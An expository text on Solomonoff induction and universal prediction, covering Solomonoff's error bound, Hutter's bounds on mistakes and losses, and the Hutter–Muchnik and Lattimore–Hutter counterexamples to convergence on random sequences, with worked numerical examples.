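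Normalisation never weakens the guarantee, because the normalised M gives every string at least as much probability as the original, so its constant in the dominance inequality is at least as good. Solomonoff argued that its errors can shrink much faster as a result. However, no program can approximate the normalised version from below.

### Checking the bound on a small mixture

The same proof works for any Bayesian mixture, including the earlier one with "always 0" at weight 1/2 and "alternate 0101..." and "fair coin" at 1/4 each. If the fair coin generates the data, its weight of 1/4 replaces 2^(−K(μ)), so K(μ) becomes 2 bits and the expected sum of squared errors should be at most 0.693. Averaging over all possible flips gives these values.

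| Step | Expected squared error | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.240 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.293 |
| 5 | 0.029 | 0.321 |
| all later steps | 0.030 | 0.351 |

The total is about half the bound. Almost all of the gap comes from Pinsker's inequality, which is nearly exact for small errors but loose for large ones. Dominance contributes almost nothing, since the expected extra log loss on these data approaches 2 bits.

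The error is smaller at step 2 than at step 3. After a first 0, the two patterns predict different second bits, so their forecasts partly cancel. After two bits, at most one pattern still fits the data, and the mixture gives it too much weight until a coin flip rules it out.

A finite total error can still include occasional large errors. Solomonoff inferred from the finite total that the errors in individual bits must decrease faster than 1/*n*, but this is true only of the general trend. Suppose the expected squared error is 1/*k*² at step 2ᵏ and zero everywhere else. The total is finite, but at step 1,024 the expected squared error is 1/100, about ten times 1/*n*. The theorem does limit the average expected squared error over the first *n* steps to at most 0.347 K(μ)/*n*.

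### A source of 1,000 bits

If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the expected sum of squared errors over the whole future is at most 346.6. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this sum, so the expected number of such forecasts is below 34,658. The same calculation gives a bound for any other positive threshold.

| Forecast off by more than | Expected number of steps, at most |
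|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,387 |
| 0.1 | 34,658 |
| 0.01 | about 3.5 million |

After a billion steps, the average squared error is below 0.00000035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.0006. These are averages over the sequences that the source might produce, and the error on some sequences can be larger. But the chance that more than 3.5 million forecasts are off by more than 0.1 is below 1%, since otherwise the average number of such forecasts would exceed the bound of 34,658. Later work derived bounds on the number of wrong guesses from the same inequality.

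The theorem does not limit when the errors occur. All 34,658 bad forecasts could come in the first hour, or the last of them could come after a trillion steps of near-perfect prediction. In Solomonoff's example, a system answers questions about algebra until its errors are tiny, and then the questions switch to linguistics. The errors grow again, but this does not contradict the theorem. A source that covers both subjects has a much longer description than one that covers only algebra, so the relevant K(μ) was larger from the start, though a forecaster who had seen only algebra could not have known this.

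More generally, a forecaster who does not know the source does not know the bound. K is not computable. Zvonkin and Levin explain that a program can produce ever better upper estimates of an object's complexity, but it cannot determine when it has reached the true value. An outside observer who has a program for μ can use its length as an upper estimate of K(μ). For everybody else, the theorem guarantees only that the total error is finite.

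### Forecasts of the whole future

Solomonoff's theorem concerns forecasts of the next bit, which can be good even when forecasts of the distant future are bad. Laplace's rule is an example when applied to the sequence 0000.... After *n* zeros, it gives a 1 the probability 1/(*n* + 2). The squares of these errors add up to only 0.645 over the whole sequence, so the rule does very well by Solomonoff's measure. But after 98 zeros, when it gives the next symbol a 1% chance of being a 1, it also gives a 50% chance that a 1 will appear within the next 99 symbols. However many zeros have appeared, the rule assigns probability 1 to a 1 appearing eventually.

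In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins had proved a theorem that rules this out for a mixture that includes the true source. The theorem requires the forecaster to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the source. An event can be any statement about the infinite sequence, such as "no 1 ever appears". If this condition holds, then with probability 1 the largest difference between the forecaster's and the source's probabilities for any event shrinks to zero. Sterkenburg uses this theorem to prove that a mixture over computable measures is reliable.

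Dominance implies the condition, because a mixture gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Laplace's rule fails the condition when the source outputs only 0s. It gives the event "no 1 ever appears" probability 0, although the source gives it probability 1.

The case of all zeros shows why the theorem works. Suppose a mixture of measures gives the sequence 0000... a prior weight of at least *w*. As *n* grows, the probability the mixture gives to *n* zeros falls to a limit L, which is at least *w* and equals the probability it gives to zeros forever. After *n* zeros, the probability that the zeros continue forever is L divided by the probability of *n* zeros, and this ratio approaches 1.

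Blackwell and Dubins's theorem gives no rate of convergence. Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total error, but only for predictions one step ahead. Blackwell and Dubins also assume probability measures rather than semimeasures, so their theorem applies directly to the mixture over computable measures and to the normalised M. Applying it to the unnormalised M first requires a convention for assigning the missing probability.

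### The assumption that the source is computable

Both results depend on μ being computable, and the proof uses this fact only to put μ on Levin's list with a positive weight. The proof assumes nothing else about the source, so the rule may change over time and each bit may depend on the entire past. The outcomes themselves need not be computable, so both results cover a fair coin, whose probabilities are computable even though its flips follow no program.

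Without the assumption, the theorem's conclusion can fail completely. Putnam's construction, applied to M, produces a sequence in which M gives each new bit a probability of at most 1/2. No program can carry out this construction, since M's forecasts are not computable, but the sequence exists as a mathematical object. M's log loss is at least one bit on every symbol of the sequence, and its forecasts never converge.

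Many uncomputable sources are less adversarial. Solomonoff also gives a more general form of the theorem that does not require the source to be computable. It replaces the constant in the dominance inequality with a factor that can shrink as the sequence grows. If the forecaster gives every string of length *n* at least a fraction α(*n*) of its true probability, the expected sum of squared errors over *n* steps is at most −½ ln α(*n*).

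Take again the coin whose probability of heads has digits that no program can list. Laplace's rule gives every string of *n* tosses at least 1/(*n* + 1) of the probability that the coin gives it, whatever the coin's bias. M dominates Laplace's rule, so the expected sum of squared errors is at most

½ ln(*n* + 1) + 0.347 K(Laplace's rule).

If Laplace's rule has a 100-bit program, the bound is about 42 for a million tosses, or a typical error of 0.006 per forecast. The bound grows without limit, so it no longer proves that the forecasts converge with probability 1. But the growth is only logarithmic, so the average squared error still tends to zero.

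## 1999–2007: Bounds on mistakes, losses and regret

Solomonoff's 1978 theorem limits how much M's probabilities can differ from the source's, but it does not directly limit the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a forecaster who knows the source has a 1/*n*² chance of a mistake at step *n*, and one who relies on M has a 1/*n* chance. The theorem allows this because the squared differences have a finite sum, yet the first forecaster expects fewer than two mistakes in total and the second expects infinitely many. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (1999), Hutter raised this possibility and proved that it cannot happen when the source is computable. Over the next eight years he extended the result to other kinds of loss.

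### Regret in log loss

The most general guarantee concerns log loss, and it follows from dominance in one line. For every computable predictor ν and every string x, taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the dominance inequality gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

The logarithms are the two total losses, so M's regret relative to ν never exceeds K(ν) bits. The random-input definition of M adds the same constant *c* as before. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* contains a version of this proof in which the rival can be any monotone machine, even one that sometimes stops producing output. The constant depends on the reference machine, and a bad enough choice can make it arbitrarily large.

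The inequality holds for all rivals at once, so the tightest limit on M's loss comes from the rival with the smallest sum of loss and program length. That rival can change as data accumulate. Suppose a 100-bit predictor loses 0.9 bits per symbol on some sequence, and a 10,000-bit predictor loses 0.5. After 1,000 symbols, the short program limits M's loss to 1,000 bits and the long one limits it to 10,500. The limits cross after 24,750 symbols. After 100,000 symbols they are 90,100 and 60,000 bits, so the longer program gives the tighter limit, without anyone having to decide when to switch models.

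### Wrong guesses on a computable sequence

The earlier argument about Putnam's detection condition also bounds the number of wrong guesses. If a program p prints the sequence, a forecaster who always guesses the symbol to which M assigns the higher probability is wrong at most |p| times, where |p| is the length of p in bits.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives two upper bounds on the number of mistakes in this case. The first is |p|, or 1,000 mistakes for a 1,000-bit program. It holds because each mistake at least halves M's probability for the sequence, and that probability can never fall below 2^(−|p|). The second is looser, at 2 ln 2 × |p| (about 1.4|p|), or 1,386 mistakes for the same program, because it applies Hutter's bound for noisy sources to a source with no noise.

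The halving argument gives the best possible bound on mistakes for Bayesian mixtures in general. For example, a mixture could give a weight of 1/1,024 to each of the 1,024 sequences that start with any ten bits and continue with zeros forever. It would then give either value of each of the first ten bits a probability of 1/2. However the forecaster breaks these ties, one of the sequences will make all ten guesses wrong, which matches the bound of log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes.

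A forecaster could also guess at random, choosing each symbol with the probability that M gives it. The expected number of mistakes is at most the sum of 1 − M(next symbol) over all steps. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that this sum is at most |p| ln 2, or 693 for a 1,000-bit program, because 1 − *a* is never more than −ln *a*. So random guessing has a slightly better guarantee than always choosing the likelier symbol when the data is noiseless, though it can be much worse when the data is noisy.

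These small limits depend on averaging over many programs. Suppose the list contains "always 0" and 1,023 other programs, each of which predicts a single 1 at a different position among the first 1,023. All have equal weight, and the data are all zeros. A forecaster that always follows the program with the earliest 1 among those that still fit the data makes 1,023 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates only one program. The mixture gives a 1 the probability 1/1,024 at the first step and does not reach 1/2 until step 1,023, so its guesses are wrong at most once. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that, in general, an error by the mixture eliminates half of the environments, by weight, while an error by a method that picks one hypothesis may eliminate only one. The error bounds for such a method can therefore be exponentially worse.

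### Extra mistakes when the source is noisy

Even someone who knows the exact probabilities of a noisy source will make mistakes. Hutter therefore compared M with an informed forecaster, who knows μ and always guesses the likelier symbol. Let E be the number of mistakes the informed forecaster expects to make in the first *n* steps. Let D be M's expected extra log loss over those steps, in natural logarithms, so that D is at most K(μ) ln 2. If M's user also guesses the likelier symbol each time, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most

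D + √(4ED + D²), which is itself at most 2D + 2√(ED).

Hutter proved this for bits in 1999 and extended it to any finite alphabet in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (2001). Coding each symbol as several bits would not have been enough, because the forecaster has to guess the whole symbol before seeing any of its bits.

Hutter proves an inequality for each step, adds these up and then chooses the best constants. For bits, a shorter argument gives the same result. The two forecasters differ only when μ gives one symbol a probability of 1/2 + δ and M gives that symbol at most 1/2. M's user then has an extra chance x = 2δ of a mistake. Because M's forecast is off by at least δ, Pinsker's inequality implies that the step adds at least 2δ², or x²/2, to D.

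Let X be the expected number of extra mistakes and *m* the expected number of steps at which the guesses differ. For a given X, the extra log loss is smallest when the extra chances are all equal, so D is at least X²/(2*m*). At each of these steps the informed forecaster has a (1 − x)/2 chance of a mistake. E is therefore at least (*m* − X)/2, which means that *m* is at most 2E + X. Combining the two inequalities gives

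X² ≤ 2D(2E + X),

and solving for X gives Hutter's bound.

If the source has a 1,000-bit program, D is at most 693. The simpler form of the bound then gives these limits.

| Mistakes the informed forecaster expects | Extra mistakes with M, at most | Extra mistakes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,386 | – |
| 10,000 | 6,652 | 67% |
| 1 million | 54,042 | 5.4% |
| 100 million | 527,940 | 0.53% |
| 10 billion | 5.27 million | 0.053% |

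If the informed forecaster makes a million unavoidable mistakes, the sharper form lowers the limit on M's extra mistakes to 53,353. In both forms, this limit keeps growing, but more slowly than the number of unavoidable mistakes, so the ratio of M's mistakes to the informed forecaster's tends to 1. The guarantee for log loss is stronger, because the excess itself stays below a constant.

The worst case is a source that is almost a fair coin. Suppose that at each of two million steps, one symbol has probability 0.513, but M gives the other a probability just above 0.5. Each step adds only about 0.0005 bits to M's expected extra log loss, so all two million steps fit within a bound of 1,000 bits. But each step also adds 0.026 to the expected number of mistakes, for a total of about 52,000 extra mistakes. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*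 shows that the bound is tight for some mixtures and sources, so no general argument can remove the square root.

Most sources are less troublesome. Leike proves that if μ's probabilities for a bit always differ from 1/2 by at least ε, the expected number of extra mistakes never exceeds D/ε. By the argument above, each disagreement uses up at least x²/2 of D. Since x is now at least 2ε, x is at most the amount used up divided by ε. For a 1,000-bit source whose probabilities are always at least 0.6 or at most 0.4, the limit is 6,931 expected extra mistakes, even over an infinite sequence.

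Hutter illustrates the difference between the two ways of guessing with a betting game. A dealer has one die with four black faces and two white ones, and another with the colours reversed, and chooses between them by a fixed rule. Each round costs $3, and a correct guess of the colour returns $5. A player who knows the rule and always names the likelier colour is wrong a third of the time and makes an average of 33 cents a round. If the same player instead names each colour at random with its true probability, they are wrong four times in nine and lose an average of 22 cents a round.

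A player who starts without knowing the rule and always names the colour M considers likelier eventually makes money. Hutter's bound implies that the expected total profit is positive after about 229 K(μ) rounds, or 229,000 for a 1,000-bit rule. Because the probabilities in this game are always 1/3 or 2/3, Leike's result applies with ε = 1/6 and lowers the 229,000 to about 62,000. Both figures are upper limits, so the player may break even much sooner.

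All of these bounds are averages over the sequences that the source could produce, and results on individual sequences vary. Leike considers a fair coin and two forecasters, one always guessing 0 and the other always guessing 1. Neither has an advantage on average, but after a million tosses their numbers of mistakes typically differ by about 800.

Large deviations in M's total forecast error are nevertheless very unlikely. Hutter (2007) measures the error at each step by the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum over all symbols of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities. The chance that the total exceeds K(μ) ln 2 by more than *c* is at most e^(−*c*/2). For the normalised M and a 1,000-bit source, this implies a 99% chance that no more than about 70,000 forecasts will ever be off by more than 0.1. The earlier calculation, which used only the average,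 gave 3.5 million.

### Losses other than mistakes

Counting mistakes treats every wrong guess as equally bad, but some are worse than others. In one of Hutter's examples, a person chooses between an umbrella and sunglasses each day. Suppose taking the umbrella brings a loss of 0.2 in any weather, while taking the sunglasses brings a loss of 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. The best policy is to take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.2. Someone who doesn't know the true chance can use M's forecast instead.

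Hutter proved that the bound on mistakes also holds for losses, with E replaced by the expected total loss of someone who knows the source. If that person expects to lose 100,000 over a million days and the weather has a 1,000-bit source, someone using M expects to lose at most 18,037 more. The result covers any set of actions and any loss between 0 and 1. Losses in other ranges can be rescaled, for example by measuring a loss of up to $50 in units of $50. In the acknowledgements to *General Loss Bounds for Universal Sequence Prediction*, Hutter thanks Solomonoff for encouraging him to derive these results.

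The 2007 paper gives a bound that is easier to remember. If L is the informed person's expected total loss, the square root of the loss with M is at most √L + √(2D). For large losses, this bound allows about 1.4 times as much excess loss as the earlier one, or 76,000 instead of 54,000 when L is a million.

The loss must have an upper limit, because a small error in a probability can cause a large loss when the stakes are high. M's errors shrink over time, but if the possible losses grow as fast as the errors shrink, the total excess loss could be infinite. The person's choices must also not affect the data. Taking an umbrella does not affect tomorrow's weather, but many decisions do affect what happens next, and these bounds do not cover them.

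Under those conditions, according to Hutter's *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (2000), M's user can make money in any passive game of chance that has a winning strategy, without knowing how the game works. This may take a long time. Hutter's general upper limit on the number of bets needed grows with the inverse square of the average profit per round, so a game with half the profit per round may need four times as many rounds.

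### A computable reasoner in an uncomputable universe

The bounds on mistakes and decisions compare M with a predictor that knows the source, and they are finite because the source is computable. The log-loss regret bound compares M with another computable predictor on the data that actually occur, without assuming anything about a source.

The forum post *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that Solomonoff's distribution does not assume a computable universe. In his view, it competes with every computable probability distribution anyone could put over the universe, including those of people who think they are reasoning about uncomputable things. According to the post's more precise version, a computable human cannot beat Solomonoff's method in total log score by more than a constant, "even if the universe is uncomputable and loves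 the human".

If a device prints the bits of an uncomputable number with no detectable pattern, a person might correctly guess which number it is but still couldn't calculate the next bit. Both the person and M would lose about one bit per symbol. If a second device repeats each bit a minute later, the person can use the first device to predict the second. A short program can do this too, so M soon does almost as well. The same is true if the first device reveals which computer programs eventually halt and other events depend on the answers. A program can look up these answers in the earlier data and use them, even though no program can compute them.

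The argument holds only if the person and M see the same data, since private information could give the person an advantage that grows forever. The person's reasoning must also be computable, and a sceptic could object that a universe with uncomputable physics might contain uncomputable brains.

The constant can also be too large for the bound to be useful. In the earlier example, an infant's innate predictor took 600 million bits to describe. M never loses much more than one bit per symbol on any binary sequence, because the fair coin is one of its hypotheses. For the first few hundred million symbols, the bound from the infant's predictor is therefore no tighter than the bound from the coin. These bounds only limit M's loss relative to other predictors, so if every computable reasoner predicts badly, M may too.

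However, if some computable method predicts an uncomputable source well, even the bounds on mistakes still hold. Rathmanner and Hutter show that M's expected extra log loss is at most that of any computable predictor ξ, plus K(ξ) ln 2 and a constant that depends only on the reference machine. If Laplace's rule has a 100-bit program, then for the earlier coin with an uncomputable probability of heads, D is at most about 83 after a million tosses, ignoring the constant. If the probability of heads is above 0.6, Leike's result then allows at most 831 extra mistakes, compared with up to 400,000 that no predictor could avoid.

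### Prediction with expert advice

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem called "prediction with expert advice". A learner sees forecasts from a set of experts, makes its own, and tries to do nearly as well as the best expert, whatever the data. Under log loss, a Bayesian mixture of N equally weighted experts has a regret of at most log₂ N bits, by the same one-line proof as before. A learner using 1,024 weather services would lose at most 10 bits more than the best one, however long it used them. M is a mixture of this kind over an infinite list of experts, with unequal weights.

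A commenter on the forum post reached the same conclusion starting from multiplicative weights, a method that multiplies each expert's weight after every outcome by a factor that depends on how well the expert did. He tried to describe this as an improvement on Solomonoff induction, then realised that the two were equivalent to within a constant. Under log loss, the natural factor is the probability the expert gave to the outcome, which makes the method identical to Bayesian updating.

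The equivalence does not extend to counting mistakes. Rathmanner and Hutter describe the simplest expert method, "follow the leader", which copies the expert with the best record so far. Suppose the experts are "always 0" and "always 1", and each bit is the opposite of the current leader's guess. The learner is wrong every time, but one of the experts is right on each bit, so the better expert is right at least half the time.

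M has the same weakness. On the sequence that Putnam's construction produces from M's guesses, M's user is wrong at every step, and again one of the two constant predictors is right at least half the time. The log-loss bound still holds on this sequence, so M's log loss exceeds the fair coin's by at most a constant, and its forecasts must approach 1/2. But the user guesses whichever symbol M gives the higher probability, and a wrong guess counts as a full mistake however close the two probabilities are. No bound like Hutter's can therefore hold for M's mistakes on every sequence. His bound avoids the problem by averaging over the outcomes of a computable source.

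Methods based on expert advice guess partly at random, so no sequence fixed in advance can guarantee that the learner errs at every step. In "follow the perturbed leader", the learner usually copies the expert with the best record so far but sometimes switches to another. Hutter's *Optimality* paper notes that the resulting bounds have the same structure as his own, even though the algorithms, settings and proofs are quite different. The expert methods need no assumption about the source of the sequence, but they have to randomise.

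### Slow convergence at single steps

A limit on the total number of errors does not show how many are still to come. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a bound on future errors that uses the data already seen. After a sequence x of *n* symbols, the expected total of future errors, again measured by squared Hellinger distance, is at most about (K(μ|x) + K(*n*)) ln 2. K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program for the source μ given access to x, and K(*n*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *n*.

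In their example, the data repeat a complex image that takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound is proportional to a million. After one copy, the source can be described by an instruction to repeat the image, so K(μ|x) falls to a few bits. By contrast, in Solomonoff's example of questions that switch from algebra to linguistics, the algebra helps little in describing what follows, so K(μ|x) stays large.

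Even this bound applies only to a total, and the guarantees for a single forecast are surprisingly weak. Take the sequence 1111... as an example. After *n* ones, M still includes programs that print exactly *n* ones and then a 0. The shortest of these is only a constant number of bits longer than the shortest program for *n*, so M gives a 0 as the next symbol a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−K(*n*)). An upper bound of the same form also holds, because the events "the first 0 comes after exactly *n* ones" are mutually exclusive. Their probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and a standard theorem limits each to a constant times 2^(−K(*n*)).

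The probability of a 0 therefore depends on how easy *n* is to describe. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a run of 1,000,000 ones with a run of 982,093. M gives a 0 very little chance after either, but the chance is greater after a million because "a million" has a shorter description. They defend these peaks in the probability of a 0 as reasonable caution, since simple numbers are more likely to mark real changes in the world. They add that somebody who had lost count of the observations would average over many values of *n*, which would smooth out the peaks.

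The peaks become rarer, but they shrink extremely slowly. For any computable function f(*n*) that is always positive and tends to zero, however slowly, M's error exceeds f(*n*) infinitely often. For each whole number *k*, a program can search for the first *n* at which f(*n*) is below 2⁻ᵏ. Describing this *n* takes only the search program and *k*, and *k* needs about 2 log₂ *k* bits. M must therefore give a 0 after *n* ones a probability of at least a constant divided by *k*². For large *k* this is far more than 2⁻ᵏ, and therefore more than f(*n*).

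Leike describes this as convergence slower than any computable function. This slow rate applies to the peaks in M's error, which is much smaller at most steps. If a 10-bit program prints the sequence of ones, the probabilities that M gives to a 0 add up to at most 6.93 over the whole sequence. Laplace's rule gives a 0 the probability 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* ones, and these probabilities add up to about 13 after a million symbols and grow without limit. Rathmanner and Hutter also point out that, on any computable sequence, M's error at step *n* is below 1/*n* for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

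A total of 6.93 means that M can give a 0 a probability above 1% on at most 693 steps. After the last of these, the error never exceeds 1%, and the same reasoning applies to any other tolerance. But no program can compute, for every tolerance, a step after which M's error stays below it. If one could, its outputs would provide a computable function that tends to zero and stays above the error, which the argument about the peaks rules out.

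## 2004–2026: Cases in which convergence fails

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees convergence with probability 1, which allows exceptions. In one harmless exception, a fair coin could in principle produce zeros forever, and M's forecast for a 0 would approach 1 instead of 1/2. The probability of this sequence is zero, and few people would object to treating endless zeros as a pattern.

Some versions of M can fail even on a random sequence, meaning one that resembles coin flips in every respect a program can check. Li and Vitányi's textbook contained a proof that this never happens. Hutter (2003) asked whether that result was true in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*. Hutter and the mathematician Andrej Muchnik (2004) disproved it in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* by constructing a version of M and a random sequence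 on which its forecasts never converge.

### Randomness of a single sequence

Per Martin-Löf defined randomness for individual sequences in 1966. Roughly, a sequence is random for a computable measure μ if it passes every statistical test of μ that a program can carry out. For a fair coin, one such test is whether the share of 1s approaches 1/2. Levin later found an equivalent definition in terms of M. A sequence is random for μ if there is a constant *c* such that

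M(x) ≤ c μ(x) for every string x with which the sequence begins.

A sequence is random with respect to μ if, for some constant *c*, M's total log loss on it never falls more than log₂ *c* bits below that of a forecaster who knows μ. The sequence 0000... is not random with respect to a fair coin. If a 10-bit program prints it, M gives 30 zeros a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰, about a million times the coin's 2⁻³⁰, and the ratio keeps growing as more zeros follow. A sequence drawn from μ is random with probability 1. The choice of M doesn't affect which sequences are random, because any two versions of M stay within a constant factor of each other.

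Dominance also limits the difference in the other direction, so on a random sequence the two total losses stay within a fixed distance of each other forever. The forecasts need not eventually agree, though, because gains and losses can cancel. If M gave the actual bits probabilities of 2/3, 3/8, 2/3, 3/8 and so on, each pair would multiply to 1/4, as it does for a fair coin. M's total loss would stay close to the coin's, but its forecasts would never converge to 1/2. Solomonoff's proof rules this out only on average, because it relies on wrong forecasts having a higher expected loss than correct ones when the bits really are coin flips.

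A mixture of two biased coins can fail to converge when the evidence for one coin repeatedly cancels the evidence for the other. Suppose one coin gives a 1 with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, both start with weight 1/2, and the data are 010101.... After each complete pair of bits, the weights are equal again and the forecast for a 1 is 1/2. After the 0 that follows, the first coin has weight 3/4 and the forecast is 3/8. The forecasts keep alternating between 1/2 and 3/8 and approach neither coin's probability.

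The mixture also never gives the data more probability than the first coin does, so the sequence would count as random for that coin if the mixture replaced M in Levin's definition. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* studies this kind of randomness. For mixtures of coins, convergence on all such sequences can fail when the list of biases has a gap, and it holds when the list contains a bias between any two numbers from 0 to 1. M quickly learns to predict 0101..., so a counterexample for M has to be subtler.

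### Hutter and Muchnik's counterexample

*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives the fuller account. It defines a sequence α from M. The *n*-th bit of α is 0 if M(x0) is at most 2⁻ⁿ and 1 otherwise, where x is the string of the first *n* − 1 bits.

α is random for the fair coin, because M never gives any of its beginnings more probability than the coin does. M starts at no more than 1. Suppose it gives x, which has *n* − 1 bits, at most 2^(−(n−1)). If the next bit is 0, the rule itself keeps M(x0) at or below 2⁻ⁿ. If the next bit is 1, then M(x0) is above 2⁻ⁿ. Since M(x0) and M(x1) add up to at most M(x), M(x1) must be below 2⁻ⁿ.

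No program can print α, but a program can compute guesses at it by applying the same rule to lower approximations of M. As the approximations rise, some value of M(x0) may cross its threshold, which turns a 0 in the guess into a 1. The first bit to change therefore always goes from 0 to 1, so the guesses only move later in alphabetical order, and they settle on α one bit after another.

Each infinite sequence, read as a binary fraction, marks a point on the line from 0 to 1. The sequences that begin with 0 fill the left half, and those that begin with 01 fill the interval from 1/4 to 1/2. In general, the sequences that begin with x fill an interval, and ν(x) is the length of the part of that interval to the left of α. The guesses approach α from the left, so a program can approximate ν from below, and ν is therefore on Levin's list of semimeasures. It amounts to a fair coin restricted to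 sequences that come before α.

Suppose α begins with 101, which places it between 5/8 and 3/4. The whole left half counts towards ν(0), so ν(0) is 1/2, while ν(1) is between 1/8 and 1/4. The predicted probability that the first bit is 1 is therefore between 1/5 and 1/3, and it is 1. Every sequence beginning with 11 lies to the right of α, so ν predicts with certainty that the second bit is 0, which is correct. Throughout the sequence, ν predicts the actual bit with certainty when it is 0 and gives it a probability below 1/2 when it is 1.

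ν can distort a mixture's forecasts forever only if it also keeps a substantial share of the weight. Suppose α has a 0 at position *n* followed by a 1, and let x be the string before that 0. Every sequence that begins with x00 lies to the left of α, so ν(x0) is at least 2^(−(n+1)). Because ν gives nothing to x1, ν(x) equals ν(x0). M(x) is at most 2^(−(n−1)), which is no more than four times ν(x).

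Hutter and Muchnik then form a new mixture,

M′ = (8/9)ν + (1/9)M.

M′ dominates everything M dominates, with a constant one-ninth as large, so it is also universal. At the places just described, M′(x0) is at least (8/9)ν(x), and M′(x) is at most (8/9 + 4/9)ν(x). The forecast for a 0 is therefore at least (8/9)/(12/9) = 2/3, although the coin's probability of a 0 is 1/2.

In a random sequence the pair 01 begins at a quarter of all positions, so the bad forecasts never become rare. Each adds at least 1/36 to the sum of squared errors. The sum therefore passes about 6,900 after a million bits and grows in proportion to the length. Solomonoff's theorem limits only the average of this sum across sequences. The total log loss of M′ stays within a constant of one bit per symbol, so the log-loss guarantee still holds.

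Normalisation does not correct the forecasts. It replaces the divisor M′(x) with M′(x0) + M′(x1), which is never larger, so the forecast for a 0 either stays the same or rises further above 1/2.

M′ gives ν eight-ninths of the weight, but Hutter and Muchnik's other proof works with any positive weight on a different hypothesis. That hypothesis's probability on α, divided by the coin's, keeps switching between 1 and 1/2. If M converges on α, the ratio of M's probability to the coin's settles down, and mixing in even a little of the new hypothesis makes the combined ratio keep changing. So M or the mixture must fail to converge on α, although the proof does not identify which.

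### Which mixtures and which sequences

That left open the possibility that a well-chosen M converges on every random sequence, which could have been a reason to prefer one reference machine to another. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff's Mixture*, ruled this out by proving that every universal mixture fails to converge on some sequence that is random for the fair coin.

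They use the same α, defined from whichever mixture is under study. They first prove an easier result, that M's forecasts for 0 and 1 along α infinitely often add up to less than 1 by at least a fixed gap. For a given M, they define a hypothesis that agrees with M along α but gives no probability to a 1 wherever α has a 0. A program can approximate this hypothesis from below, so it has a fixed positive weight in M, and it keeps that weight because it matches M along α. At every 0 in α, the hypothesis leaves unassigned the probability that M gives to a 1, which stays above some fixed amount, and this produces the gap in M's forecasts.

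The main theorem concerns the forecast for the bit that actually occurs, and its proof is by contradiction. If that forecast converged to 1/2 on α, a program could use this to describe long initial segments of α in noticeably fewer bits than they contain, which is impossible for a random sequence by Levin's condition.

Some semimeasures dominate the whole list without being mixtures over it. Lattimore and Hutter leave open whether any of these converges on every random sequence.

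The chance that coin flips produce α, or any other sequence on which M fails, is zero. The exceptions are also confined to a narrow group. α is limit-computable, so a forecaster that knew which programs halt could print it. Lattimore and Hutter report a theorem by Kenshi Miyabe that every version of M converges on "2-random" sequences, which pass even the randomness tests that use knowledge of which programs halt.

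Other predictors avoid the problem. Hutter and Muchnik first consider D, a mixture over all the computable measures, which leaves out the semimeasures that lose probability. They prove that D's forecasts converge to μ's on every sequence that is random for a computable measure μ. But no program can separate the measures from the other semimeasures, and D is not even limit-computable.

They therefore widen the class slightly. Besides the measures, the new class includes functions that behave like measures on strings up to some length *n* and assign zero to longer strings, as long as their total probability exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. A program can list this class, and a mixture over it, called W, is lower semicomputable. W also converges on every random sequence. Every computable measure has positive weight in W, so the proof of Solomonoff's theorem applies to W too. W is not universal in Levin's sense,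 because it does not dominate all the semimeasures on his list.

D's stronger convergence comes with much larger constants. The *i*-th measure on D's list has weight 2⁻ⁱ/*i*⁶, so a hypothesis in position 1,000 has a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶⁰. The usual weight 2⁻ᴷ would be about 2⁻²⁰, up to a constant factor. The bound on D's total error along a single random sequence grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of the source, while Solomonoff's bound on the average total error grows linearly.

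### Patterns in only some of the bits

A second kind of failure concerns sequences that are only partly predictable. In 00 11 00 00 11..., for example, the first bit of each pair may be anything, but the second always copies it. Anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every second bit perfectly.

If the free bits come from a fair coin, "flip and then copy" is a computable source, so the usual convergence theorem applies. It does not apply if no computable source produces the free bits. In that case, the log-loss bound does not show that M's forecasts of the copied bits converge, because it only compares M's total loss with that of a forecaster that gives each free bit probability 1/2 and copies the rest. M might have a lower loss than this forecaster on the free bits and a higher loss on the copies, and still satisfy the bound.

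Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), however, proved in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that if a program can recognise which strings fit a pattern, the probability that normalised M gives to the bits fixed by the pattern tends to 1, whatever the other bits are. Unnormalised M can fail even on repeated bits. Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe sequences of repeated bits on which the probabilities M gives to 0 and 1 for the copies keep adding up to less than 1 by a fixed amount, so the probability of the correct bit cannot tend to 1. The missing probability belongs to hypotheses that print nothing further, so the wrong bit need not get the higher probability.

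This failure may depend on details of the definition. Bauwens and Kuznetsov think it also occurs for some, but not all, of the semimeasures that dominate Levin's list. They also note that the 2011 proof of success relied on a private communication, and they could find no public version of it, so nobody could extract a rate of convergence from the proof. Their own paper gives a full proof with rates.

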